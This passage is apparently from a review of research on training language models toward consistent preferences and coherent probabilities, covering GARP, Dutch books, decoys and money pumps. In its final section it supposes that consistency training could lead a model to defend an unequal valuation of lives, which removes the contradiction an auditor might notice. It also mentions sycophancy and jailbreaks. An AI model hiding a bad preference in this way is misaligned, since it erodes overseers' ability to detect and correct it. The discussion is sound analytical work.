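The closest training experiment aimed to predict real people's choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, trained Chronos-2, Amazon's time-series forecasting model, on simulated shoppers whose purchases satisfied the axiom. They used it to predict the choices of 154 people, only 20 of whom satisfied the axiom, in an earlier experiment with 50 budgets and three goods. Training reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next five, ten or 15 choices.

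It is unclear whether the model improved because the simulated shoppers were consistent or because they always spent exactly their budget, which an untrained forecasting model might not predict that people do. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to train another copy on shoppers who spend their whole budget but choose at random.

Aguiar and Kashaev also raise three objections to training with a penalty. The penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how much weight to give it, and evidence from human subjects suggests that the efficiency index depends heavily on how researchers design the test.

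There is more evidence for probabilities. If someone states probabilities that contradict one another, a bettor can combine bets into a Dutch book, which makes a profit whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. In one example, a model assigned probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two non-overlapping ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the combined range. With bets that pay $1, a bettor could buy the two ranges for about 78 cents in total and sell the combined range for about 82 cents.

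All 15 models were incoherent to some degree when each question came in a separate session. GPT-OSS 120B's contradictions almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions at once. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for the coherence of a whole group of answers, but they did not train any. *Revealed Rationality* cites others who have, including Kim and colleagues (2026), who reduced one kind of incoherence by fine-tuning on a measure of self-consistency.

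### Whether training carries over to other questions

Some improvements carry over to questions the training data did not cover. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on noisy comparisons raised commutativity by 18 points, although the training data apparently did not include the same pair in both orders. The model may have learned to judge the summaries' content and so relied less on their position.

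Negation invariance, by contrast, fell slightly after training on ordinary questions and rose only when the data included opposite ones. Similarly, Buchanan and Foster had to add separate penalties to keep a worse third portfolio from having much effect on Llama's preferences. Of these training experiments, theirs comes closest to testing decoys.

None of the experiments asked for prices. To test directly whether training on choices carries over to prices, researchers could train one copy of a model on choices between hotel rooms and another on prices for the same rooms. They would then test both copies with the checks that Ford and colleagues used on dollar values. If the copy trained on choices stated more consistent prices than the original model, the training would have carried over.

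*Do Language Models Think Consistently* (2025) compares the values that models favour in short and long answers. It suggests linking the two formats by training on them together, but does not test this.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that could work better for decoys. The model first answers a clean prompt. It then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains something that should make no difference, such as the user's opinion. The target answers come from the current model, so developers do not have to reuse answers from an older one.

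For decoys, the question with two options could serve as the clean prompt, and the model would be trained to state the same preference when a decoy is added. But when a model's choices contradict its prices, neither question is the clean one, so training could change the choices, the prices or both to make them agree.

### What people learn from losing money

The trades that could have taken 150 points from the student in the gambling experiment are an example of a money pump. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a model's cyclic choices in the same way to take money from the person the model acts for.

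In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) carried out such trades with people and found that reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. Cox and Grether (1996) also reduced reversals, using markets in which people priced the gambles repeatedly. Experience can make people's answers more consistent, at least for gambles they have seen several times.

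People can learn this way because they remember their losses. A language model that answers each question in a new session would accept the same losing trades every time, unless someone described its losses in the prompt or trained it on them. Andrews suggests that a second model could write new choice problems based on the first model's mistakes. The second model would play much the same role as the trader.

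Losing money pushes people to be consistent, but any consistent set of answers will stop the losses. The student's price for the long shot was too high. He could have lowered it, or he could have left it alone and raised his price for the safer gamble to match. Either change would have ended the trades, but the second would have left him with two wrong prices instead of one.

### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

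*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that the prices people state can be consistent with one another and still depend on an irrelevant number. The researchers asked people whether they would buy products such as wine and chocolates at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the highest price they would pay. People with higher digits tended to name higher prices, but most people still priced the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

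A model could do the same and pass both checks of Ford and colleagues. Suppose it overvalues every hotel room by $100. If its prices for two rooms should be $300 and $380, it answers $400 and $480, and the difference is still $80. The checks use only differences, so they can't detect the error. A booking agent that used these prices to decide whether to book a room at all would still pay too much. Ford and colleagues recommend comparing models' judgments with those of real people where possible.

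Irrelevant numbers can also make answers less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added a note to each forecasting question saying that the user knew little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%. This note was among those that raised incoherence the most, possibly because it pulls the probabilities of an event and its opposite toward the same number, though they must add up to 100%. If the right answers are 40% and 60% and the note moves both halfway to 70%, they become 55% and 65%, which add up to 120%.

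More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. More capable models may be better at both, so this does not show that training for coherence would improve accuracy. The link was also weaker in a sorting test by Liu and colleagues. Mistral 7B's judgments were more transitive than Llama 3 8B's, but its rankings correlated less with people's (0.28 against 0.38).

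### Making a bad preference consistent

The main objection to training for consistency is that it could strengthen preferences a model should not have. For example, GPT-4o may say that all lives are equal but rank Japanese lives above American ones in its choices. Training could resolve the contradiction by making the model value the lives equally in its choices, or by making it defend the unequal ranking. Either change would reduce a penalty based only on inconsistency. The second would also remove the contradiction that might have alerted an auditor to the problem.

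GARP cannot detect a bad preference either. An assistant that spent the whole office budget on tea every week would satisfy GARP perfectly, even if everyone in the office drank coffee.

Andrews accepts that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals. He replies in *Revealed Rationality* that the penalties should complement human feedback and other training signals, which would determine what the model prefers. This answers the objection only if those signals are strong enough to correct bad preferences. Suppose the people in the office say they prefer coffee to tea at several prices. A consistency penalty could then help the assistant apply that preference at prices nobody asked about. If the feedback covers only the quality of the assistant's writing, the penalty could just as easily lead the assistant to prefer tea consistently.

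Choosing axioms involves judging which preferences are acceptable. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty does not allow a person to prefer known risks to unknown ones just because they are known. Some people would want an assistant to be cautious in that way, for example when it chooses between a well-studied medicine and a new one. Andrews therefore points to weaker sets of axioms that permit such caution. Developers would have to decide which set to use before training a model to satisfy it.
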